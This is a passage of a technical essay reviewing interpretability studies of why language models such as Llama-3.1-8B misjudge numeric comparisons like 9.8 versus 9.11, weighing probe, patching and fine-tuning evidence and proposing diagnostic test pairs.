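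Two of the features Sandoval describes as too strong have values of 15.1 and 4.6 in the failing run, and 9.8 and 2.8 in the correct one. He calls both of them numerical features in his explanation, but in his own list he labels one as a detector of question-and-answer patterns and the other as a marker of question prefixes. A simpler explanation may be that these features are stronger in the failing format because it looks more like a question and answer. Sandoval acknowledges that he inferred the labels from when the features are active and didn't test what the features cause.

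Differences in late layers are even harder to interpret. At layer 29, a feature that Sandoval associates with correct reasoning has a value of 6.8 when the model answers incorrectly and 19.0 when it answers correctly. He interprets this as the model suppressing a late correction. By that point, though, the two runs are close to producing different answers, so any feature that represents the upcoming answer should differ between them.

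He also tried to repair the error by changing individual neurons, which is closer to Transluce's method. He selected eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in the chat format and tried to move their values towards those from the run that gave the right answer. This failed completely, and only one of the eight differed enough between the formats for the change to mean much. Sandoval concludes that the right and wrong answers depend on the same neurons, and that removing the error would break the comparison.

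That conclusion is too strong, because eight neurons may be too few. Transluce raised accuracy by 21 percentage points with 500. If each neuron contributes a little, eight might not visibly affect the output, while 500 could change many answers.

### What two repairs say about one cause

If both repairs work, they might act on the same cause at different points. Attention in layer 10 could bring in the context that makes 9.11 look like a verse, and the verse neurons could then respond to it, so blocking either step would help. Sandoval's measurements are weakly consistent with this, since most of the neurons he examined at "9.11" were slightly more active in the chat format, typically by about 0.06. But he didn't check whether these were the neurons Transluce had switched off.

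Both repairs could also work by removing unrelated influences. Suppose a verse reading adds 1.5 logits in favour of 9.11, the chat format adds another 1.5 for a different reason, and a correct decimal comparison adds 2 in favour of 9.8. The model then answers 9.11, which leads by 1 logit. Removing either the verse reading or the influence of the format puts 9.8 ahead by 0.5, because neither is strong enough to cause the error alone.

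A third change, adding 1.5 logits to every shorter numeral, would also put 9.8 ahead by 0.5. The model would then give the right answer even though the verse reading and the effect of the format were both still present.

Research on editing facts in models has similarly found that locating a fact doesn't necessarily help in changing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used a form of activation patching to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then edited various layers to change it. How well an edit worked was essentially unrelated to where patching located the fact. The study covered two models and one simple kind of factual knowledge, so it doesn't show that patching never helps find a good place for a repair.

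Locating the error did help in *RESCUE* (2026), which describes repairs for recurring mistakes by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The method selects components that seem to contribute to a mistake, refines the selection, and switches those components off. Random selections of the same size, refined in the same way, didn't produce effective repairs. Switching off the selected components changed Llama's results on a broader evaluation by at most 1.25 percentage points.

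Those controls are better than the ones in either study of 9.8 and 9.11. They make it likely that the selected components affect the mistakes, but they don't show what the components do. The refinement step trains the selection to produce right answers, so it can end up with any set of components whose removal helps, even if removing them compensates for a fault elsewhere.

An intervention that causes an error may not show why the error normally occurs. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports experiments on small learned prompts that each make a model perform one operation on a string of digits. Leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between the prompt and its input stopped 63 of 66 prompts from working. Ordinary inputs contain no such gap, so the result doesn't show how much position contributes when the prompts fail in normal use. The same caution applies to Sandoval's reverse transplant,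 which made the plain format produce 9.11 by inserting values that don't normally occur there.

Applying both repairs to Llama together would give more information than applying either alone. Researchers could ask the same questions with no change, with the verse neurons switched off, with the layer 10 transplant, and with both, and record how far the gap between the two logits moves each time. The repairs probably act on the same route if their combined effect is about as large as the larger single effect, and on separate influences if it is close to the sum of the two. Researchers could also measure the verse neurons after the transplant, because their activity should fall if layer 10 triggers them. The questions would need to include pairs such as 9.1 and 9.85, where the longer numeral is larger, to distinguish a repair from a general shift towards shorter numerals.

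## Mixed notation: comparisons that probes can read and models cannot state

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in both repair studies, also does badly on questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The first number is 570 in scientific notation, so the answer is 580. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,600 such questions. The models named the larger number 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But linear probes trained on the models' internal states picked the larger number at least 93.5% of the time.

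The paper's title gives one interpretation of that gap. Another is that the probes perform some of the computation attributed to the models.

### The questions and the scores

Yuchi and colleagues generated pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and converted one randomly chosen number in each pair to scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for the final test. To get the model's written answers, they prompted it with one solved example followed by the new question and always took the most probable next token.

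| Model | Probe | Answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
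| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%, both without a separate reasoning stage. The near-chance scores may therefore be a problem of small models, although both of these models still made errors. Outsiders can't probe either one. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) reports that accuracy also drops substantially when numbers appear in scripts or formats that are rare in training text, even though the mathematics is the same.

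Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared two numbers with 100% accuracy when both were in the same notation. The choice of numbers probably explains the apparent conflict with Sandoval, who got the wrong answer for 9.8 and 9.11 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two prompt formats. In the decimal version of Yuchi and colleagues' data, each number had at least two digits before the point and randomly added digits after it. Two such numbers almost always differ before the point, so a model could compare them perfectly without understanding decimal places.

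### Reading a size and reading a comparison

One kind of probe estimates the size of a single number from the residual stream at the numeral's last token. It predicts $\log_2 x$ rather than $x$, so doubling a number always adds 1 to the value the probe has to predict. In the best layer of Mistral-7B, half of the estimates were within about 2.3% of the true value.

With an error of 2.3%, this method can tell 570 from 5,700, but not from 580. On a base-2 log scale, 570 is 9.155 and 580 is 9.180, a gap of 0.025. A 2.3% error is 0.033 on that scale, which is already larger than the gap, and comparing two numbers means subtracting two estimates that each have an error. Across the models, the method became less accurate once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and it did no better than chance when they were within about 15%.

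The other kind of probe estimates which number is larger. It reads the stream at the last token of the whole prompt, and its training labels are simply "first larger" or "second larger":

$$P(a > b) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the stream, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant, and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability. A score above zero means "first larger". This probe doesn't need to recover either size. It can be badly wrong about how much larger 580 is than 570, as long as the score has the right sign. It also reads from a position where the model may already have combined the two numbers. On close pairs, it was much more accurate than subtracting sizes in four of the seven models.

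Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe at that last position to predict the log ratio of the two numbers, $\log_2(a/b)$. It did better than subtracting two separate estimates in every model, so reading from the end of the prompt helps by itself. But in the same four models, the either-or probe was still much better on close pairs. The researchers suggest that these models carry out the comparison internally. That's reasonable, but the training method could account for part of the difference, because an either-or probe learns mostly from cases near the dividing line, while a ratio probe has to fit the whole range.

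The models also encode size less uniformly across the two notations than the 2.3% figure suggests. In Mistral, a single probe trained on both notations explained over 99.8% of the variation. A probe trained on ordinary numerals explained only 56% when tested on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary numerals. So a direction that fits both notations exists, but the model may not use it. If the parts of the model that compare ordinary numbers rely on a direction that fits only ordinary numerals, they would receive a distorted size for 5.7 × 10². This would explain why models do well within one notation and badly across two, but nobody seems to have tested it.

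On scientific papers, where numbers serve as measurements, dates, labels and much else, the typical error of the size probe rose to 19%.

### Does the probe do the comparing?

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the basic concern that a probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model computes. This concern applies particularly to number comparison, because comparing two sizes takes only a subtraction, which a linear probe can do itself.

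The plane that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how this could happen, because it represents both numbers' sizes before the model's neurons compare them. On a log scale, a probe with weights 1 and −1 on the plane's two directions would compute 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 for 99 and 61 and output "first larger". For 12 and 61, it would compute 2.5 − 4.1 = −1.6 and output "second larger". A successful probe on mixed notation may therefore show only that the model represents both sizes at the end of the prompt.

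Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers train the same kind of probe on labels that it can learn only by memorising, then measure how much better it does on the real task. Yuchi and colleagues report no such control, but this matters little here because they tested their probes on new pairs, where memorising the training pairs wouldn't have helped.

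A different control would be more revealing. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a model's training data, also asks for the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences. For these number pairs, a good candidate is a classifier that looks only at the first digit of each numeral. The description of the data suggests that both numbers in a pair started with the same number of digits, in which case the exponent never decides the answer. If the researchers also drew the numbers evenly, the first digits match in one pair out of nine. Someone who compares first digits and guesses when they match would be right

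$$\frac{8}{9} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{9} \approx 94.4\%$$

of the time. The probe on OLMo-2 scored 93.5% and the one on Llama-3.1 scored 94.8%, so these two may be picking up little more than first digits. The probes on Qwen3 and Llama-2, at over 98%, must have had something better. This doesn't rescue the spoken answers, of course. A model that could use even the first digits would have scored far above 57%.

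The comparison between probe and answer is also uneven, because each probe learned the task from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model was given one solved example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on those 8,000 pairs, the average gap between probe and answer shrank from 39 percentage points to 5, and Llama-3.1's answers became more accurate than the original probe. Part of the 39-point gap therefore came from the probes' training on the task, although this second comparison is not perfectly fair either, since fine-tuning changes the model and probing does not.

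The prompts differed too. The probes read the models' states on a bare question, without the solved example, so they would not have detected any disruption that example caused to the comparison.

Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate how the models use the information the probes find. Hindupur and colleagues investigated this for ordinary whole numbers by changing the model's internal representation of the numbers' sizes and observing that its answer changed. Without a similar experiment on mixed notation, the probe results support only the claim that the models' states contain enough information to answer most of the questions, which is narrower than the claim in the title.

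### Naming a position instead of a number

Llama-2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, which is why they scored about 50%. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 switched to naming the number in the other position every time. Mistral and the DeepSeek version of Llama showed the same tendency less strongly. The swap had little effect on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

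The researchers explain that these models copy the position of the answer in the example. But the paper contradicts itself about the original example, with the right answer second in the error analysis and first in the printed prompts. If the printed prompts are correct, Llama-2 chose the opposite position from the one in the example. In either case, the order of the example determined Llama-2's answer, rather than the values of the numbers.

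This resembles Gemma-2-2B's tendency to answer Yes. Measuring the same gap, between the logits of the two possible answers, would show whether the tendency masks a correct comparison.

Unlike Gemma, models with this habit apparently made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so the habit can't be a fixed preference that always overrides the comparison. It seems to take over when little usable information about the values reaches the output. That fits a weak or missing comparison better than a good comparison with a badly placed threshold, assuming the researchers used the same prompt format for same-notation and mixed-notation pairs.

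More examples helped every model. With up to five examples, in which the correct answer alternated between first and second place, the position bias disappeared in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2 but persisted in the DeepSeek version of Llama. But the small models stayed around chance on pairs within about 7% of each other, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. The two GPT models scored 75% to 85% on these pairs. The either-or probes also did much better than size estimates on close pairs in four models, which is probably the paper's best evidence that models have information they don't use when answering.

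### Fine-tuning as a repair

For the fine-tuning, Yuchi and colleagues used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. They added these matrices only to the parts of the attention heads that determine where to read from and what to copy, and went through the training pairs three times. This light fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the errors on average.

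In a second version, they trained the model and an either-or probe together, with the probe attached nine tenths of the way through the layers. The training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong text and $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the probe's penalty for naming the wrong side. Because the second penalty depends on the model's internal state, it also trains the added matrices to make the comparison easier to read.

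Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%. This 3.2-point gain is over ordinary fine-tuning, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement over the base models. The DeepSeek version of Qwen improved by 11 points, while the other six models improved by 1.9 on average. Llama-3.1 lost 0.6 points, which is ten questions out of 1,600 and could easily be chance.

Yuchi and colleagues take the result as evidence that better internal knowledge causes better answers. That may be true, but the probe's label is the same fact the model has to output, so the extra penalty may help by giving the model more feedback on the task. To check, one could add the same amount of feedback at the output instead and repeat each training run with different random seeds.

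The abstract's stronger wording credits better representations of magnitude, but another result in the paper's appendix makes that hard to defend. Adding a penalty for wrong size estimates didn't improve answers, and only the penalty on the comparison helped. The researchers say size estimates on these data were already so accurate that there was little left to gain. That's plausible, but it means the experiment can't show that better size estimates lead to better answers.

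There is some evidence that imprecise representations of numbers contribute to errors in arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that the precision of models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter a model, explained a large portion of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the embeddings to fit a regular pattern reduced these errors. This intervention changes how the model represents numbers without training it on the answers to comparison questions.

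Fine-tuning clearly works on this task, but how well the improvement generalizes is unknown, because the training and test questions shared one template and had only positive exponents. A model could reach these scores by learning to line up the leading digits of 5.7 × 10² and 580, which would not help it compare 9.8 and 9.11.

### Too late, or lost at the end?

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to use information that a probe can read because the information arrives too late. For numerals in scientific notation, the size probes worked best near the top of the model. The either-or probes also became accurate at later layers than the size probes.

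A model has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once per token, so a result that appears in layer 28 can't feed a step that the model learned to do in layer 15. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the comparison of two ordinary whole numbers is complete by layer 15 of 28, which leaves 13 layers to find the chosen number and start writing its digits. If the size of 5.7 × 10² becomes available only after the layers that compare numbers, the comparison can't use it. If the comparison finishes near the last layer, there may be no layers left to turn "the second is larger" into the answer's first digit, 5.

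A comparison result that arrives too late to be used would be a different failure from the one *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* describes in Gemma, where the right answer is present before the last layer and that layer corrupts it. Skipping the last layer should help Gemma but have no effect on a late result, because the model never turned that result into an answer. A late result should also hurt accuracy more when the model has to name a number than when it has to say Yes or No, since naming a number takes an extra step after the comparison.

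The evidence for late arrival is thin so far. Yuchi and colleagues found that models whose first three layers gave better probe results also gave better answers, but they present the link to timing as speculation. They tested only seven models, and two of those answered by position. The link is also much weaker for the probe accuracies in the table, whose correlation with untrained answers is about 0.45, which could be chance with so few models.

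Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea directly in *Hopping Too Late*, using questions that need two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They collected cases where a model knew both facts separately but failed on the combined question. Then they copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same run, at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This back-patching gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

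The words "at least one" matter for number comparisons because a comparison has only two likely answers, and a 32-layer model offers 496 ways to copy a later layer into an earlier one. Some copy would almost certainly give the right answer by luck. To test the late-arrival explanation on 5.7 × 10² and 580, researchers would have to choose the two layers using one set of pairs, then use the same layers on new pairs, with the numbers in both orders.

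Even a clean success with back-patching would not prove that timing was the problem. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that back-patching works on two-fact questions because it strengthens information that the early layers recalled too weakly. Measurements by Biran and colleagues don't clearly support the timing explanation either. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed, but in two of their six models it became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

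A model could also lose a result partway through its layers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found layers in Llama 3.2 3B that often "break" an arithmetic result that a probe could read one layer earlier. For division, this happened at the fifth layer in over 10% of cases, but the paper warns against relying on the method in the lower layers because correct results were so rare there.

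Probing the fine-tuned models would be an easier way than back-patching to test whether the original models compute the comparison too late to use it. If so, fine-tuning should have moved the comparison to earlier layers, and the models that improved most should show the largest shift. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the original models but do not report layer-by-layer results for the fine-tuned ones.

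## Length, digit strings and other shortcuts

A model may compare the numbers correctly but too late, or lose the result near the output. It might instead reach 9.11 by a simple rule that works for most numbers in its training text but fails on this pair. The rule most often suspected is that the number with more digits is larger, which is always true of whole numbers. But other rules also give 9.11, and most published tests on decimals can't distinguish between them.

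### Four rules and the pairs that separate them

The table compares true value with three shortcuts. The length heuristic gives no answer when both numerals have the same number of digits. The whole-number reading compares the digits after the decimal point only when the parts before it are equal. String order, like dictionary order, compares characters from the left and stops at the first difference. If the shorter string runs out first, the longer one counts as larger.

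| Pair | True value | Length heuristic | Whole-number reading | String order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| 9.8 and 9.05 | 9.8 | 9.05 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | no answer | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| 9.1 and 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 98 and 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 98 |

The length heuristic and the whole-number reading give different answers only for 9.8 and 9.05. All four rules get 9.1 and 9.11 right, so a correct answer on that pair is almost no evidence of understanding. String order can't produce the famous error, because it matches numerical order whenever two decimals have the same whole part. It can go wrong when the whole parts have different numbers of digits, as in 98 and 112 or 9.7 and 10.2.

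The whole-number reading differs from true value by a power of ten. If $F$ is the true value of the part after the point and $k$ is the number of digits in it, the whole-number reading compares

$$W = 10^k F$$

For 9.8, $F$ is 0.8 and $k$ is 1, so $W$ is 8. For 9.11, $F$ is 0.11 and $k$ is 2, so $W$ is 11. When both numerals have the same $k$, the rule multiplies both values of $F$ by the same power of ten, so it orders them correctly.

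A model could also ignore the decimal point and compare 98 with 911. For decimals with the same whole part, this gives the same answers as the length heuristic whenever the lengths differ. Final answers on such pairs cannot show which of the two a model used, so "length" below covers both.

### A length signal in Gemma

Singhvi's *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* is the main source for the claim that a model uses length as a shortcut. He found the Yes–No direction for each set of pairs by subtracting Gemma's average internal state for false statements from its average for true ones. The direction for whole numbers of different lengths had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the other directions, which had similarities above 0.85 with one another. He takes this as a sign that Gemma compares such numbers by their length.

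The lower figure could arise even if the model uses no shortcut. When two whole numbers have different lengths, "a > b" is true exactly when a has more digits. Subtracting the averages therefore also captures any length information the model stores, whether or not the model uses it to answer. In the decimal sets, the longer numeral is presumably larger in some pairs and smaller in others, so the length information should mostly cancel out. If the direction for whole numbers of different lengths were the shared direction plus a perpendicular component for length, that component would need to be 1.33 times the size of the shared one to lower the cosine to 0.6.

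Even a cosine of 0.6 is a strong overlap, because two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's residual stream usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero.

A model that relied on length should also do well on whole numbers of different lengths, because the longer one is always larger. But Gemma was about as good at separating true from false statements for these numbers as for whole numbers of equal length. It did worst on equal-length decimals, where none of the four rules predicts an error.

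Singhvi also reports that, after he removed the 50 most harmful neurons, the remaining errors still depended on decimal length when the correct answer was No. This is more direct evidence, but it fits the whole-number reading equally well, since both rules favour 9.11 over 9.8.

The clearest sign that digit count affects comparisons comes from models that make almost no errors. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* measured how far apart six models' internal states were for neighbouring numbers. The states for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbours, with no such jump around 15. Four of the models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, chose the larger of two whole numbers at least 99.9% of the time, but their logits for the two options were further apart when the numbers had different digit counts, even among pairs with the same ratio.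 In Llama 3 8B, the gap averaged 8.39 when the digit counts differed and 7.77 when they matched.

Llama 3 encodes 9 and 10 as one token each, so it can't get this cue by counting tokens. It must have learned from text that 10 belongs with the other two-digit numbers. Roundness may also contribute to the jump, because 10 and 100 are the roundest numbers in the tested ranges. Checking for a similar jump at 20 or 200, which are round but don't add a digit, would help separate the effects of roundness and digit count.

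An intervention on Llama suggests that the length cue has some influence on the model's comparisons. Shifting the state in layer 5 along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the logit gap by 0.62, about 70 times the effect of a random direction. In layer 16, the same kind of shift changed it by only 0.02. A change of 0.62 is too small to overturn a gap of 8, but it could decide a comparison that was already close. Decimal comparisons may be that close, but the experiment didn't include any.

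### Llama fails on the wide gaps

Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% when both decimals had one digit after the point. On Transluce's queries, in which the longer decimal was always the smaller number, it scored 55%. So Llama, unlike Gemma, seems to start making errors when the lengths differ. The two models answered different kinds of questions, but one shortcut seems unlikely to explain both models' errors.

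Neither the length heuristic nor the whole-number reading alone can explain that score. Perhaps Llama's answers depend on both a shortcut and the true comparison, and are sometimes right because the true difference is large enough to outweigh the shortcut. The five pairs Sandoval tested give a rough check on this idea. Both rules give the wrong answer for all five, but Llama chose wrongly on two of them in the question-and-answer format.

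| Pair | Difference in value | Difference in whole-number reading | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 0.79 | 2 | wrong |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 0.69 | 3 | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 0.58 | 5 | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 0.15 | 21 | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 0.05 | 76 | right |

This is the reverse of what the weighing idea predicts. Llama failed on the two pairs with the largest true difference, which should be the easiest. The whole-number reading also favours the wrong answer by the smallest margin in those pairs. If Llama were weighing either shortcut against true value, it should have failed first on 7.85 and 7.9.

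The order of the numbers doesn't explain the pattern, assuming the prompts followed the order in Sandoval's list. The larger number comes first in both pairs Llama got wrong, but also in two of the three it got right.

The failed pairs all contain an 11. "9.11" is a famous date, and 10.9 and 10.11 were both versions of Apple's desktop operating system. A general habit of reading decimals as Bible verses fits less well, since it should affect 8.7 and 8.12 as much as 9.8 and 9.11. Perhaps strong associations with particular numerals interfere, and Llama compares the decimals properly when a pair lacks them.

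Five pairs are weak evidence for that. If Llama's two errors were distributed at random, they would fall on the two widest gaps one time in ten. It is also unclear which prompt Sandoval used for this format. But the result on 8.7 and 8.12 shows that Llama doesn't apply either rule to every pair.

### Numbers as separate digits

Sandoval explains the error using a finding about how models store numbers. Levy and Geva (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B store a number's digits separately instead of storing the number as a single value.

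When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the rest right. When it compared whole numbers up to 999 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171, it chose wrongly in 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. A model that compared noisy estimates of the numbers' values should make most of its errors on the units, where the numbers are closest, and very few on the hundreds.

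To look for the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained probes that place each digit $t$ on a circle:

$$\text{circle}_{10}(t) = [\cos(2\pi t/10),\ \sin(2\pi t/10)]$$

With one such probe per digit, the probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral, on numbers left out of their training data. A probe that instead used one circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, found the exact number less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so its tokeniser doesn't force it to represent these numbers digit by digit.

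The second result is weaker evidence against a stored value than it seems. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are less than a fifth of a degree apart, so an estimate within 2% of the true value would nearly always count as a failure. Yuchi and colleagues found estimates about that accurate in Mistral, and Hindupur and colleagues could change Qwen's answers by shifting its representation of size. A model can hold both exact digits and an approximate size, and Levy and Geva themselves allow for more than one representation.

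Another experiment tested whether Llama uses the digits it encodes. Given "375 + 0 =", the model normally answers 375. Reversing the part of its state that encodes the tens digit moves that digit to the opposite side of the circle, from 7 to 2, so the answer should become 325 if the model uses that encoding. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time. The encoded digits therefore affect the output, at least in a task that requires copying them.

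Comparing digits may depend on something other than their arrangement on a circle. The circle suits addition, where 9 plus 1 gives 0 and a carry, but it puts 9 next to 0, and no straight line through it orders the ten digits from smallest to largest. To find that 8 is larger than 1, the model would need a further step or a separate representation of size.

Representing digits separately doesn't by itself cause the 9.11 error. A model that represented the 8 in 9.8 and the first 1 after the decimal point in 9.11 as tenths would have enough information to compare the two numbers correctly. The mistake comes from lining up the digits incorrectly. Whole numbers line up on the right, so 8 and 11 become 08 and 11, and 11 is larger. Digits after a decimal point line up on the left, so they become 80 and 11, and 80 is larger. A model trained on far more whole numbers than decimals might use the wrong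 alignment. Nobody seems to have looked for this inside a model, and Levy and Geva's experiments included only whole numbers.

### Similar as strings or similar as numbers

A numeral such as 911 can be either a quantity or a string, which may allow another kind of shortcut. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* compared models' similarity ratings for whole numbers with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with their edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1.

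On average across six models, the logarithmic measure alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. So the ratings mainly followed numerical size, but the similarity of the numbers as strings of digits also clearly contributed.

In a more practical test, the models had to choose the test tube with the concentration closest to a target. For a target of 785 parts per million, for example, the options were 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, which is 6 away, but 685 differs from 785 in only one character. The table gives the share of wrong choices for three of the models.

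| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

GPT-4o almost never made this mistake, although in July 2024 it was among the models that called 9.11 larger than 9.9. A model can therefore get that comparison wrong without a strong bias towards similar-looking strings.

The highest error rate, Llama-3.1-8B's 47% on long numbers, is hard to interpret because a model that picked a tube at random would be wrong 50% of the time. The model may have often matched strings or mostly guessed. Adding cases where the closer number also looks more similar would distinguish the two, because a string-matching model would get them right and a guessing model would still get half of them wrong.

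Edit distance also can't show which of two numbers is larger, since the distance between 9.8 and 9.11 is the same in both directions. The test-tube results show that a string-like reading of numerals can override their size. To produce the answer "9.11", that reading would also need an order that puts 9.11 after 9.8, such as the order of dates or software versions.

### Weighing the numeral against the unit

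Quantities with units offer a cleaner view of competing cues. For a pair such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, Sasaki and colleagues write the true difference as the sum of a part for the numerals and a part for the units:

$$\log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numerals and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units in metres. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

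They measured how strongly each model preferred one quantity over the other, using the average log-probability per token of each possible answer. They then fitted linear models to 20,000 comparisons to see which facts about a pair predicted this preference, and tested the fit on new pairs. The results below are for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. In the close pairs, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

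| What predicts the model's preference | Variation explained, all pairs | Variation explained, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| How much larger the numeral and the unit are | 71% | 6% |
| True difference in length | 69% | 2% |

For close pairs, which numeral and which unit is larger predicts Qwen's preference far better than how much larger they are, as one would expect if the model used crude cues. But when the units in a close pair differ, the larger numeral always comes with the smaller unit, so the two cues give the same information. For those pairs, the fit shows that Qwen consistently leans towards one kind of quantity, such as the one in the larger unit, but not that two cues compete within a pair.

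Sasaki and colleagues also trained a method to find the parts of Qwen's internal state that carry the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, then replaced each part with the corresponding part from another question. Qwen's answers followthe replacements more reliably than when the researchers targeted the two lengths on a common scale. This suggests Qwen stores the two differences separately instead of converting both lengths to metres.

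The intervention doesn't show that Qwen combines the two differences crudely. It counted as successful when the model's answer matched the sign of the sum above, which gives the correct comparison, so a model that added the differences exactly would also pass. The evidence for heuristics is therefore mainly the fitted preferences and the drop in accuracy for close pairs.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of numeral length, because every numeral had three digits after the point. The numeral with more digits was therefore always the larger one, and a model that only counted digits would perform much like one that compared sizes. Writing the same measurement as 1.2 m in some questions and 1.200 m in others would reveal the difference, because it would change the number of digits without changing the correct answer.

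### Pupils who compare decimals

Children make the same mistakes, for reasons that teachers can often identify. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), a library of documented errors in school mathematics, cites research on pupils who think 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), a plan for teaching fractions, warns of a related error, in which pupils expect a larger denominator to give a larger fraction. Education researchers call both errors whole-number bias.

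Teachers can diagnose the rule behind a pupil's answers with the Decimal Comparison Test, in which the pupil picks the larger number from each of 24 pairs. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013) describes how the test sorts pupils into those who think longer decimals are larger, those who think shorter decimals are larger, apparent experts, and others. The test needs several types of pair because some pupils fit a group on two types but not on the rest.

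Some pupils think shorter decimals are larger, so they correctly choose 9.8 over 9.11. Most discussions of language models overlook this mistaken rule, but they should consider it, because a model trained only on pairs like this to fix its errors could learn the same rule and appear fixed.

The comparison with pupils has limits. Chen and colleagues describe pupils' misconceptions as stable procedures that reappear from one problem to the next, but Llama compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly and 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly. It would probably be classified among the "others".

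### An experiment that would separate the rules

A test for models could follow the same plan, using zeros to change some properties of a number while keeping others fixed. Adding a zero to the end of 9.4 gives 9.40, which has the same value but more digits and a larger whole-number reading. Putting the zero right after the decimal point gives 9.04, which has more digits and a smaller value but the same whole-number reading.

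| Pair | True value | Length heuristic | Whole-number reading | Shorter is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 and 9.4 | 9.7 | no answer | 9.7 | no answer |
| 9.7 and 9.40 | 9.7 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 9.7 |
| 9.7 and 9.04 | 9.7 | 9.04 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 9.4 and 9.73 | 9.73 | 9.73 | 9.73 | 9.4 |

Each rule produces a different pattern of errors. A model that reads the digits as whole numbers fails only on the second row, one that follows length fails on the second and third, and one that prefers shorter decimals fails only on the last. Testing for string order would require adding a few whole numbers, such as 98 and 112.

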